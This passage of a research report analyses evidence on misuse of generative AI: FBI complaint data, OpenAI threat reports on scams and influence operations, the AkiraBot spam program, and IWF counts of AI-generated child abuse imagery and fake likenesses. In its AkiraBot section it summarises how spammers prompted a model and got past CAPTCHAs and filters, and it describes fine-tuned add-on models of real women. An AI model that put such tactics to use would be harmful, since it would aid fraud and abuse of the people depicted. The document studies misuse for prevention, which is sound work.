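Hotlines receive reports of child sexual abuse material, some of it made with AI. They are good at picking up images that circulate on large platforms, where users or the platforms can recognise and report them. They tend to miss images that stay on one person's computer, and they provide little information about the abuse of adults. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that figures from NCMEC, the main American hotline, cover only the United States, and that notices to platforms under European law may include several reports of the same incident. Hotlines don't handle fraud or hacking, so their figures can't show how common sexual imagery is compared with other misuse. Adding hotline figures to police figures could count some cases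 twice, since the FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC in 2025.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's figures for 2025 were the first to show losses from AI-related scams (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses from online crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, or 71%. The table compares AI-related complaints with all complaints for some of the crime types in the FBI's report.

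| Crime type, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | 1,204 | 1.8% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
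| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

Investment fraud, extortion, personal data breaches and phishing are the four largest types both among all complaints and among the AI-related ones, though in a different order. If demand determines where people use AI, we should expect roughly this. The share of each type that is AI-related is harder to interpret. Models write phishing messages easily, so criminals probably used AI in more than 0.4% of phishing, and the victims probably couldn't tell. Someone who lost money after watching a fake video of a celebrity has more reason to mention AI, and others may mention it only because the scammers claimed to trade with it.

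The totals can mislead. Only 42 malware complaints were AI-related, but as a share of all malware complaints, that is the second-highest rate of any crime type. The count is low mainly because few people report malware to the FBI at all.

The true losses could be much larger than $893 million. Mengesha and colleagues point out that $7.28 billion of the investment losses came from a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with synthetic media. If AI played a part in all of it, AI-related investment losses would be more than eleven times what victims reported. They also cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private American organisation that handles consumer complaints.

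Fraud statistics probably over-count large losses, because a person who has lost their savings has more reason to file a complaint than one who has lost $20. They under-count frauds in which the use of AI went unnoticed, and they leave out harms that nobody would report as fraud. Opinion manipulation, the largest category in the 2023–24 news reports, has no row in the FBI's tables.

### Whether the mix has changed

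The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to AI Index figures reported by the security blog RockCyber. TechRound (2026) gave 346 for 2025, perhaps because contributors add older cases later. One of the database's editors told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

Within that total, reports of malicious use grew fastest, rising eightfold since 2022. Scams and disinformation were prominent among them. The classification counts deliberate disinformation as malicious use, so a fall in reports of AI-generated misinformation in 2025 doesn't show that propaganda declined. A language model sorted the incidents, and the researchers had not yet fully validated the results.

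Fake depictions of people still seem to dominate the news-based records. Tactics that depict people made up 55% of the counts in the data from Marchal and colleagues, and deepfakes made up 52% of the incidents that TechRound reported (179 of 346). The two categories differ, so the small drop is not evidence of a decline, but there is no sign that another kind of misuse has overtaken fake depictions of people.

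The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share, some are losing it and others come and go. But a falling share can hide a growing problem. If reports of cyberattacks doubled while reports of all AI harms tripled, cyberattacks' share would fall by a third.

The records disagree most about cyberattacks. Cyberattacks barely appear in the 2023–24 news reports or the FBI's complaints, yet Anthropic devotes a large part of its 2026 report to them and says that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. That is good evidence that serious cases now exist, but not that they make up a larger share of misuse. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the trend for large financial companies but gave up. In the breach reports they used, breaches at such companies fell from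 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and they judged the fall to be mostly noise. They could not classify deepfake investment scams either. Complaints about investment fraud rose by half between 2024 and 2025, but nobody knows whether the number of attempts rose faster.

One analysis, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) among other sources, describes current monitoring as dependent on raw news counts, without standard definitions or any adjustment for how widely people use AI. A change in the mix of misuse would be easier to detect if one organisation repeated the same count every year. The FBI could provide the first such comparison for AI-related fraud in its next annual report, if it keeps the category and defines it the same way.

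## Feared and observed misuse of text models

The developers of the first capable text models had no record of misuse to learn from, so they had to guess what to guard against. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its text model GPT-3 in June 2020. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse the company had prepared for with the misuse it actually saw.

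### What OpenAI prepared for

OpenAI first aimed its rules and detection systems at misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. It later stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common.

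OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion), and the company feared that propagandists would use the model to mass-produce them. When it tested longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which spread misleading content or make it look popular, could be the greater risk.

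A length limit does little to prevent misuse, because a propagandist can ask for an article one paragraph at a time, and an advert for a miracle cure fits in a few lines. OpenAI had also misjudged which work people would want to hand over. One person can write an article in a day, but filling a page with approving comments used to require either many commenters or someone willing to type all the comments.

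This early experience fits both explanations of misuse, since short spam was easy for GPT-3 to write and already in demand. OpenAI gave no counts of each kind of misuse. Until shortly before the company published its account, developers had to join a waiting list, which may have kept some propagandists out.

### What scammers hand to the model

OpenAI began publishing regular reports on banned accounts in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025. Like Anthropic's, these reports cover selected cases, so they are better evidence of how people misuse ChatGPT than of how often they do.

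OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a typical scam into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The scammer contacts a stranger, stirs up strong emotion, and asks for money. In the first scam case the company published, in February 2025, the ping was often a friendly reply to a social media post about golf. The scammers were looking for American men in their forties who worked in medicine.

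An operation that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", probably based in Cambodia, used AI at all three stages of its scam. ChatGPT wrote adverts for an invented dating agency, and the scammers paid social networks to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men who responded and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each man to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers worked out how much they could extract in a final payment, which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim once he had paid. Their messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

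Even this fairly automated scam needed paid advertising, accounts on several platforms and a way to collect money. OpenAI believes that a scam's method of finding victims matters a good deal to its success, however much AI the scammers use.

Most requests from scammers are more mundane. The people behind "False Witness" posed as lawyers who could recover money for victims of earlier frauds, and used ChatGPT most often to translate messages. They also had it make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules and allocate desks and dormitory places. All the scam operations OpenAI had banned that year used AI mainly to carry out familiar scams faster and on a larger scale.

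Scammers did not always need a model. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes "Wrong Number", a scam that offered people high pay for trivial jobs such as liking social media posts. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate their conversations with victims in both directions, but the introductory WhatsApp and Telegram messages did not seem to come from it. Those messages could be the same for everyone, so stock text was good enough. The model saved more work later, when the scammers had to answer what each person had written.

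OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The estimate probably undercounts scammers, because a request to translate a friendly message looks innocent on its own.

### AkiraBot

The spam program AkiraBot shows in more detail what a text model can add to a long-established practice like spamming. It posts advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows on small businesses' websites. Its operators are selling search engine optimisation, a service that is supposed to move a website up Google's results. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* puts the price at about $30 a month and calls the offer a scam.

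*AkiraBot*, an analysis by the security company SentinelOne, which obtained the program's files, explains how AkiraBot writes its adverts. The program copies text from the target's website and sends it to GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with an outline of the advert and an instruction to act as a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages. The model returns an advert that names the business and briefly describes what it does.

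AkiraBot then has to deliver the advert, and many websites use CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to keep programs out. AkiraBot imitates an ordinary visitor's browser, including the installed fonts and the time zone, and turns to CAPTCHA-solving services if that fails. It also sends its traffic through many other computers so that the messages do not all seem to come from one place.

The program's logs list more than 420,000 targeted websites. Files from January 2025 record over 80,000 successes and about 11,000 failures, but a success means only that the website accepted the message. Nobody knows how many website owners read the adverts or paid.

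The spam began before its operators used AI. SentinelOne found a spam comment from 2023, and the oldest web address dates from January 2022. Earlier campaigns for the same services used consistent wording, which a filter can easily recognise. The model words each advert differently, and SentinelOne thinks this probably helps the messages get past filters. It did not compare success rates with and without the model, so it is unknown how much the model helps. Filters can still look for the web addresses in the adverts, although the operators change these addresses frequently.

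Personalized adverts would not have been worth writing by hand. At two minutes each, 80,000 of them would take about 2,700 hours. If one recipient in 10,000 bought a single month of the service, the operators would earn $240. Without a model, they would presumably have kept using a template. The model wrote personalized messages quickly enough to make them worthwhile even for a very low-value crime, but it did not get them past CAPTCHAs, which the operators put a lot of work into bypassing themselves. OpenAI disabled the access key after SentinelOne shared its findings.

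### Was language holding scammers back?

Translation appears so often in these cases that fluency might have been the main barrier. If it was, scams should grow faster in languages that models have only recently learned to write well, such as Swahili, than in English.

"Wrong Number" is the best example supporting the language explanation. Its operators, who spoke Chinese and probably worked in Cambodia, sent messages in Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Haitian Creole, English, Spanish and German. Staffing an office in Cambodia with speakers of all six languages would be difficult. OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who drafted phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) in Chinese, English and Japanese. The hackers asked the model to adjust the tone and use regional vocabulary, and OpenAI concluded that they wanted fluency, local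 detail and speed.

These cases show that criminals use models to cross language barriers, but not that scams in the newly reached languages have grown, because the company lists languages without counting attempts in each. Google Translate already covered all six languages in "Wrong Number" before ChatGPT existed, so the uplift from models is only their improvement over Google Translate.

Even a sharp rise in Japanese phishing would have several possible causes. Attackers might turn to Japan because its people have money, because somebody has started selling ready-made copies of Japanese banks' websites, or because English-speaking targets have become wary. Investigators could rule out some of these by checking whether fraud that involves little writing, such as using stolen card numbers, rose in Japan at the same time.

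Some criminals had already overcome the language barrier by hiring people who spoke the language they needed. The workers in "Date Bait" included Indonesian speakers, and OpenAI found that the operation used ChatGPT partly to translate between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors. In the Philippines, a marketing company used ChatGPT to write political comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. Its staff presumably could already write in both, so ChatGPT just saved them typing.

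Other operators had a fluent model and still published clumsy text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. An article on its website called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. One of the operators also made the logo for a Telegram channel that posed as an American news outlet and promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT could have corrected both errors in seconds, but the operators either didn't notice them or didn't think they mattered.

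Fluency probably matters most in long conversations, where a victim has time to become suspicious. It seems to matter less to the people who produce propaganda.

### How far influence operations reach

Propagandists did misuse OpenAI's models, as the company had feared in 2020, and many of them wanted short comments. The Philippine operation, "High Five", had ChatGPT analyse posts about politics, suggest themes for replies and write comments of up to ten words on each theme. A Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", posted a video that smeared a Pakistani activist and then generated 220 comments about it. The video showed 199 comments, so the operation probably wrote most of them.

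OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, where 1 means that the activity stays on one platform and real people hardly share it. The table groups the 14 operations that OpenAI rated in June 2025 and in four reports from February to October 2026.

| Rating | Operations | Main way of reaching people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STORM-2035; Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs | Short posts by fake accounts on X |
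| 2 | High Five; VAGue Focus; Helgoland Bite; Uncle Spam | Comments and posts on several platforms |
| 3 | Sneer Review; Fish Food; International Burke Institute | Posts on several platforms, some from accounts with many followers |
| 4 | Trolling Stone; No Bell; Bogus Bylines | Articles placed in news outlets |
| 5 | Dark Clark | A front organisation with local staff, and forged evidence |

Half the operations got no further than category 2. "High Five" posted thousands of comments, but OpenAI found none with more than nine replies, likes or shares. The two campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used ChatGPT to make cartoons and write comments, some of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Most of the campaigns' posts got little or no response.

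The operations in category 4 placed articles in news outlets, partly because the category is defined by mainstream media picking up the material. Still, when editors accepted them, the long articles that OpenAI worried about in 2020 spread further than most of the short comments. "No Bell", a probably Russian operation, placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists.

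"Bogus Bylines", an influence operation from Iran, used the same method with seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare pitches to editors, but the published stories often drew few comments or reactions.

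The most successful operation, "Dark Clark", relied heavily on people. Its Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented manager called Mia Clark. They recruited local staff, who wrote much of what the centre published and apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material.

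When they did use ChatGPT for the campaign, the effects could be serious. Antoniuk notes that it wrote fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

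None of the six operations rated in June 2025 scored above 3, while four of the eight rated in 2026 scored 4 or 5. Influence operations might be becoming more effective, or the rise might reflect which cases the company chose to publish, especially as its October 2026 report focused on invented journalists and organisations. Better writing by the models is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because people did most of the writing in "Dark Clark".

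The account that posts a message may affect its reach more than the wording does. In "Fish Food", a Russian operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six tweets are a small sample, and their texts were not identical, but slightly better wording from a model could hardly have made up that difference.

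The Russian operation "Stop News" also did not attract a large audience, despite using AI more elaborately. It used ChatGPT to write video scripts and then, in some cases, prompts for other companies' video models. Its TikTok channel, which had an AI-generated newsreader, averaged 105 likes per video, and its main X account had 172 followers.

### Why operators continue with so little effect

Influence operators persist even when hardly anybody responds. "Stop News" and the Iranian operation STORM-2035 both returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned and exposed them. The company believes the people behind "High Five" also tried several times to come back.

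Some of these operations are expensive, so ease alone may not explain them, even if posts are now so cheap that a tiny effect is worth having. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports described 300 people working on influence operations in one province, with similar teams elsewhere. By the user's own account, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. A government that pays hundreds of people for such results must either want influence very much or judge the work by something other than public response.

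The internal documents suggest that operators often need to satisfy a superior or a client. "High Five" used ChatGPT to write sales pitches with statistics about its own campaign. The instructions for "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. If the person who pays the operators counts posts, a model that writes posts and progress reports is useful to them even if the posts persuade nobody.

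Public engagement may also be the wrong measure for some operations, because a campaign to frighten one person can succeed without any likes. According to the Chinese user's reports, harassment had driven some dissidents to post less or give up entirely, and OpenAI warns against taking those claims lightly.

The same user's requests gave OpenAI an unusually clear example of displacement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become prime minister of Japan, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal may have delayed the team but did not stop them, because they already had staff, accounts and access to other models.

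Copying can also be easier than generating. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the International Burke Institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to a false author. The operators had a model that could write articles, but genuine academic work was free and probably looked more credible. The institute has objected to press coverage of the findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* points out that the institute's reply did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

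In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in the magazine WIRED's collection of AI use in elections around the world that year. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody had meant to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that the demand for misinformation deserved more attention than the supply of tools for making it.

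The sample contains only cases that somebody noticed and recognised as AI, and the models of 2024 were weaker than today's. A few hundred dollars may also be too much for a teenager with a grudge, though it is a trivial sum for a political campaign. But the argument also applies to much of the text propaganda. If a person needs half a minute to write a ten-word comment, 5,000 comments take about 42 hours, or roughly a week's work. A marketing company can pay someone to do that without AI. A scammer who speaks only Chinese would find it much harder to replace the model in a conversation with somebody who speaks only Kinyarwanda, because an extra week of work would not help him understand the replies.

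## How image and video misuse changed as generation improved

A propagandist without a text model can hire someone to write, but until recently nobody could cheaply make a realistic video of an invented scene. Video models therefore supplied something that people could not simply buy elsewhere, which makes video a better test than text of what happens when a capability gap closes.

The best counts of image and video misuse are of child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it, has monitored AI-generated examples since early 2023. Its analysts counted both still images and videos before and after video models improved.

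### Stills and videos in 2024 and 2025

British law treats an AI image that looks like a photograph the same as a photograph. Cartoons and other plainly artificial pictures fall under a different statute, and the IWF counts them separately. For 2024, the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports 7,063 realistic images and videos and 581 non-photographic ones. For 2025, the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 realistic and 82 non-photographic ones. The 14% rise that newspapers reported covers only realistic items, so the legal definition is the same in both years.

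The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports 13 AI videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic stills in 2025, for a combined total of 8,029 stills and videos that year. Subtracting the 13 videos from the 2024 total leaves 7,050 stills.

| AI-generated items | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
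| Realistic stills | 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |
| All realistic items | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Video as a share of realistic items | 0.2% | 42.9% | |
| Non-photographic items | 581 | 82 | −86% |
| All items | 7,644 | 8,111 | +6% |

Video rose from about one in 540 realistic items in 2024 to three in seven in 2025. If its share had not changed, analysts would have found about 15 videos in 2025.

The number of AI items of all kinds rose by only 6%, much less than the headline figure, because realistic items rose by 966 while non-photographic ones fell by 499. As models improved, some material that would once have been non-photographic may have become realistic enough to fall into the other legal category.

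The test for calling something AI-generated may also have changed. In 2024, analysts applied the label only if an item's source or metadata suggested it. Euronews (2026) describes a wider test, under which analysts can also rely on obvious mistakes in the picture or a statement from the victim. Analysts using the wider test would find more AI videos, but probably not thousands more. The first fully synthetic video that the IWF found, in early 2024, was low quality, and analysts probably would not have mistaken many like it for real recordings. However, some altered recordings were already convincing, and the 2024 count may have missed a few of them.

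The count of AI stills, by contrast, is probably too low. In 2025, analysts found that they could no longer rely on a picture's appearance to tell that it came from a model. They may have classified more AI stills as ordinary photographs, which would account for part of the 35% fall. A better model can therefore lead analysts to record less misuse.

### When the videos appeared

The IWF (2025) also published figures for the first six months of 2024 and 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals gives the figures for the second half of each year.

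| Period | Webpages with AI material | AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 42 | 2 |
| July–December 2024 | 151 | 11 |
| January–June 2025 | 210 | 1,286 |
| July–December 2025 | 281 | 2,157 |

The webpage figures for the second half of each year are approximate because they assume that the half-year counts, like the annual ones used here, cover only realistic material. Between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, the number of webpages rose by about 39%, while the number of videos rose 117-fold. The number of videos grew by another 68% in the second half of 2025.

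Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and the IWF thinks their availability may have contributed to the rise. Its analysts also suspect that some producers switched from still images to video, although the IWF doesn't record this.

### Old demand in a new form

The demand for this material is much older than generative AI. The IWF has existed for about 30 years, and even in 2025 about 95% of the 63,682 criminal videos and 99% of the still images it assessed were not AI-generated. The number of people who wanted such videos is unlikely to have grown a hundredfold within a few months, but the ability to make them did change in that time. This favours ease of production as the explanation, at least for when the misuse rose and what form it took.

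Ease of production does not fully explain this pattern. Realistic stills were already possible in 2024 and presumably remained easier to make than videos, so people who only did what was easiest would have kept making stills. Yet AI accounted for 5.4% of the criminal videos in 2025 and only 1.0% of the stills. The IWF also reports that many of the AI items its analysts see required techniques that can take months to master, which suggests that the people who made them were strongly motivated. Most likely, demand was already strong but the tools had not been able to meet it.

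The producers adopted video much faster than the mass cyberattackers in Allodi and colleagues' study adopted new exploits. Some of those attackers reused the same exploit for years. Cost may explain the difference, since new exploits were expensive to build, while open-weight models are free to download.

### Did analysts just look harder?

The IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and on what the public reports to them. For example, *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge* (Munoz Aroca, 2023) describes a 2023 investigation in which analysts spent a month examining AI images from a single dark web forum. Of the 11,108 images they checked, 2,978 broke British law, and 2,562 of those were realistic. That is more than a third as many realistic images as in the IWF's entire count for 2024. The IWF's ordinary count for 2023,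 which excluded the forum investigation, was 42 webpages with realistic AI material, according to that year's edition of its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*.

A general increase in searching cannot explain the surge in video. The British government gave the IWF the power to search proactively in 2014, long before the surge. The IWF (2026) assessed 6% more reports of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024 and confirmed 7% more, while reports with realistic AI material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491.

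The rise in reports does not explain most of the increase in videos. The number of videos per report grew about a hundredfold, from 0.07 in 2024 to 7.0 in 2025. If analysts had only searched more sites of the same kind, they would have found more pages, but not so many more videos on each.

They could still have moved to sites that specialise in video. One report can cover a page with many items, so a few large collections can change the annual total considerably. Ten pages with 300 videos each would supply most of the 2025 count. The 265-fold increase is therefore an unreliable measure of how much more video people made, though they almost certainly made more.

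The fall in still images is less certain. AI reports contained about 37 realistic items on average in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If analysts had found three more pages with 1,000 stills each in 2025, the count would have risen instead of falling by 2,464.

### Changes in reporting

Changes in reporting can also cause a surge in reports without any change in what people make. The American hotline NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which contained information that anyone could act on. More than 12,000 others concerned existing abuse material that companies had found in training data. A little over 7,000, or about 0.5% of the total, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI material, and about 30,000 more concerned attempts to generate it.

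The reporting form added to the confusion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says companies ticked the same box for known material in training data, new AI-generated images, and text prompts for such images. The public misunderstood the scale of the problem for months.

The IWF's analysts assess each video themselves, so a change in how one company filled in a form could not have raised their count from 13 to 3,443. Public reports may still have led them to more videos, particularly as people became aware of AI video.

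### Changes in the number of offenders

The number of videos could also have risen because there were more offenders, but it could have risen without them. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) quotes an official of Britain's National Crime Agency, who said that police were arresting nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse, which is about 12,000 a year in Britain alone. One person can make hundreds of videos, but even if a different person had made each of the 3,443 videos, they would number less than a third of those arrested in a year.

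For the same reason, the counts do not show whether the makers included newcomers, as the ease explanation predicts, or only established offenders. Police could investigate this by comparing the histories of people they arrest for AI material with those of other offenders. The monthly number of arrests does not show how many offenders are new, and without figures from earlier years it does not show whether offending has grown.

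### The return of stills in 2026

The number of AI stills did not stay low, which suggests that producers had not permanently switched from stills to video. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI stills between January and June 2026. That is 40% more than the 4,512 the article gives for all of 2025, or 38% more than the slightly higher figure in the IWF's annual data. The average number per half-year had almost tripled.

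The new figures cover only stills, so they don't show whether video kept growing. But the 2025 fall in stills now looks more like a quirk of counting, or a brief change of interest, than a lasting shift to video. The new rise is also hard to explain simply by stills becoming easy to make, because models could already make realistic ones in 2023, three years earlier. Further improvements in the models, wider access, more offenders or more searching could all have contributed.

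A separate source makes it less likely that searching was the only cause. Report Remove is a British service where children can ask for help blocking sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) says the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Children made these reports about their own images, so the total does not depend on where IWF analysts looked. However, it includes images edited without AI, and publicity may have encouraged more children to come forward. The surge of sexualised images from Grok, which started in late December 2025 and continued into January, could have increased both misuse and awareness of it.

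### Forged documents

Image models used to garble text, which made them nearly useless for forging a receipt or a driving licence. The models of 2025 and 2026 render text well. People had long wanted to pad expense claims and use false identities, so if legible text was the missing ability, forged documents should have followed much the same course as video.

The record from before the change fits this expectation. In the news reports they collected up to March 2024, Marchal and colleagues linked counterfeits to a medium three times, each time to text rather than images. They linked falsified evidence to images 16 times, but that category can also include fake photographs of events. The fake bar association card that the "False Witness" scammers made with ChatGPT is a later example of the expected misuse, but a few examples can't show that it became more common.

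Forged documents are harder to count than abuse images because they rarely circulate in public. An employee sends a false receipt to one accounts department, which either pays it or deals with the matter privately. Companies that sell detection software see more of these documents, but their figures should be read with caution. Each company counts only what its product flags among its own customers, and it benefits if other businesses become alarmed. If it adds a test for AI images in June, its figures may show a rise from zero that month even if the forgeries began in January.

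The effect probably also varies by type of document. A person with basic editing skills could already change the total on a genuine receipt, so AI would mostly save time. Suppose forging a receipt by hand takes an hour and brings in $20. Few employees would bother, but more might if it took one minute. AI's ability to produce legible text should therefore lead mainly to more small false claims by ordinary people. Accountants who looked only for large frauds could miss most of these claims.

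A fake identity document is often only one step in a longer fraud. If a bank checks the document number against an official database, or compares the photograph with the applicant's face during a live call, cleaner lettering does not help the fraudster pass. In such cases, a better image model may hardly change the number of successful frauds.

Refund and insurance claims could be used to test whether image models' ability to produce legible text affected fraud. A customer who falsely says that a vase arrived broken needs only a photograph of a broken vase, with no writing in it. Image models could produce that photograph before they could produce a convincing repair bill. If poor text had been holding fraudsters back, forged bills should have increased faster than faked photographs of damage once models could write legibly. If both increased together, a growing willingness to use AI would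 be a better explanation. Insurers and retailers could make this comparison from their old claims, provided they apply the same detection method to every year.

### Voices and faces

Fraudsters were already using cloned voices and faces by early 2024, when impersonation was the most common tactic in the news reports. The FBI's figures on AI-related scams start in 2025, so they have no baseline from before fraudsters could clone voices and faces.

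Investment fraud was the most costly type of AI-related fraud in the 2025 complaints, with average losses of about $145,000 per complaint, compared with about $14,500 for all other AI-related complaints. Fake celebrity videos are one way to attract investors, but the FBI's category also covers other uses of AI, so these figures do not measure losses from impersonation.

About 6.0% of complaints about investment fraud mentioned AI, compared with 0.5% of those about business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. This gap may reflect a difference between recorded and live deception. A fraudster can show one good celebrity video to thousands of people, while someone imitating a manager on a live call usually deceives one company at a time and can't redo a bad sentence.

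By early 2024, criminals had used fake colleagues on a video call to persuade a finance worker to transfer $25 million. If the ability alone had been enough, many others would probably have copied them, but the low share of business email complaints that mention AI suggests that few did. Live imitation may have remained difficult, or victims may not have recognised it. Criminals may also have had little reason to bother, since an ordinary email in the boss's name still worked.

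### How long the delay was

The delay between better generation and a visible rise in misuse can be estimated only for abuse videos. IWF analysts first saw AI videos in early 2024. They found 11 in the second half of that year and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. If the open-weight models released in early 2025 caused the jump, the rise was visible within about six months, and the IWF describes the new models as instantly popular with offenders. The year or so before those releases was mostly the time the technology took to become good enough, after which people took it up within a few months. Both estimates are based on when analysts found the videos, so people may have begun making them in large numbers somewhat earlier.

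The starting point for forged documents is fairly clear, because image generators could produce legible text by 2025, but there is no comparable data series for measuring when forgeries increased. Any delay between the two would probably appear longer than it was, since a false receipt may be discovered only when an auditor checks old claims. Impersonation, by contrast, is easy to find in the records of 2023 and 2024, but those records begin too late to show how soon it followed the first convincing synthetic voices.

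Annual statistics are too coarse to measure a delay like the one for video. A fraud that took off in January 2025 would not have appeared in the FBI's annual figures until 2026, by which time criminals could have been using it for more than a year. The IWF, by contrast, published its count for the first half of 2025 on 11 July, less than two weeks after the period ended.

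## How custom models, access and safeguards redirect misuse

People who wanted AI abuse videos mostly had to wait for somebody to release a capable model, but people who wanted sexual pictures of a particular adult often built the missing ability themselves or paid somebody else to build it. Demand can therefore lead people to create new abilities as well as exploit existing ones.

### Tools that demand built

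Before generative AI, people used Photoshop to make fake sexual pictures of real people. The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) reviews research on the forums that grew up around such videos, where members shared technical advice and posted their results. People with no technical skill can use commercial "nudify" websites and apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Researchers have studied 20 of the websites and 29 of the apps, and found that many of the websites target women.

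General-purpose image models couldn't draw everyone these users wanted to depict. A model trained on thousands of photographs of a film star can draw her, but it can't draw a minor influencer who isn't in its training data. Fine-tuning adds this ability by training the model further on pictures of one person. The most popular method leaves the original model unchanged and stores the result of the extra training in a small add-on file, which other people can download and use with their own copy of the model.

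Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these custom models on Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Between November 2022 and the end of 2024, users uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which other users downloaded about 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. They also looked more closely at 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger library of AI models, and found that 96% depicted women.

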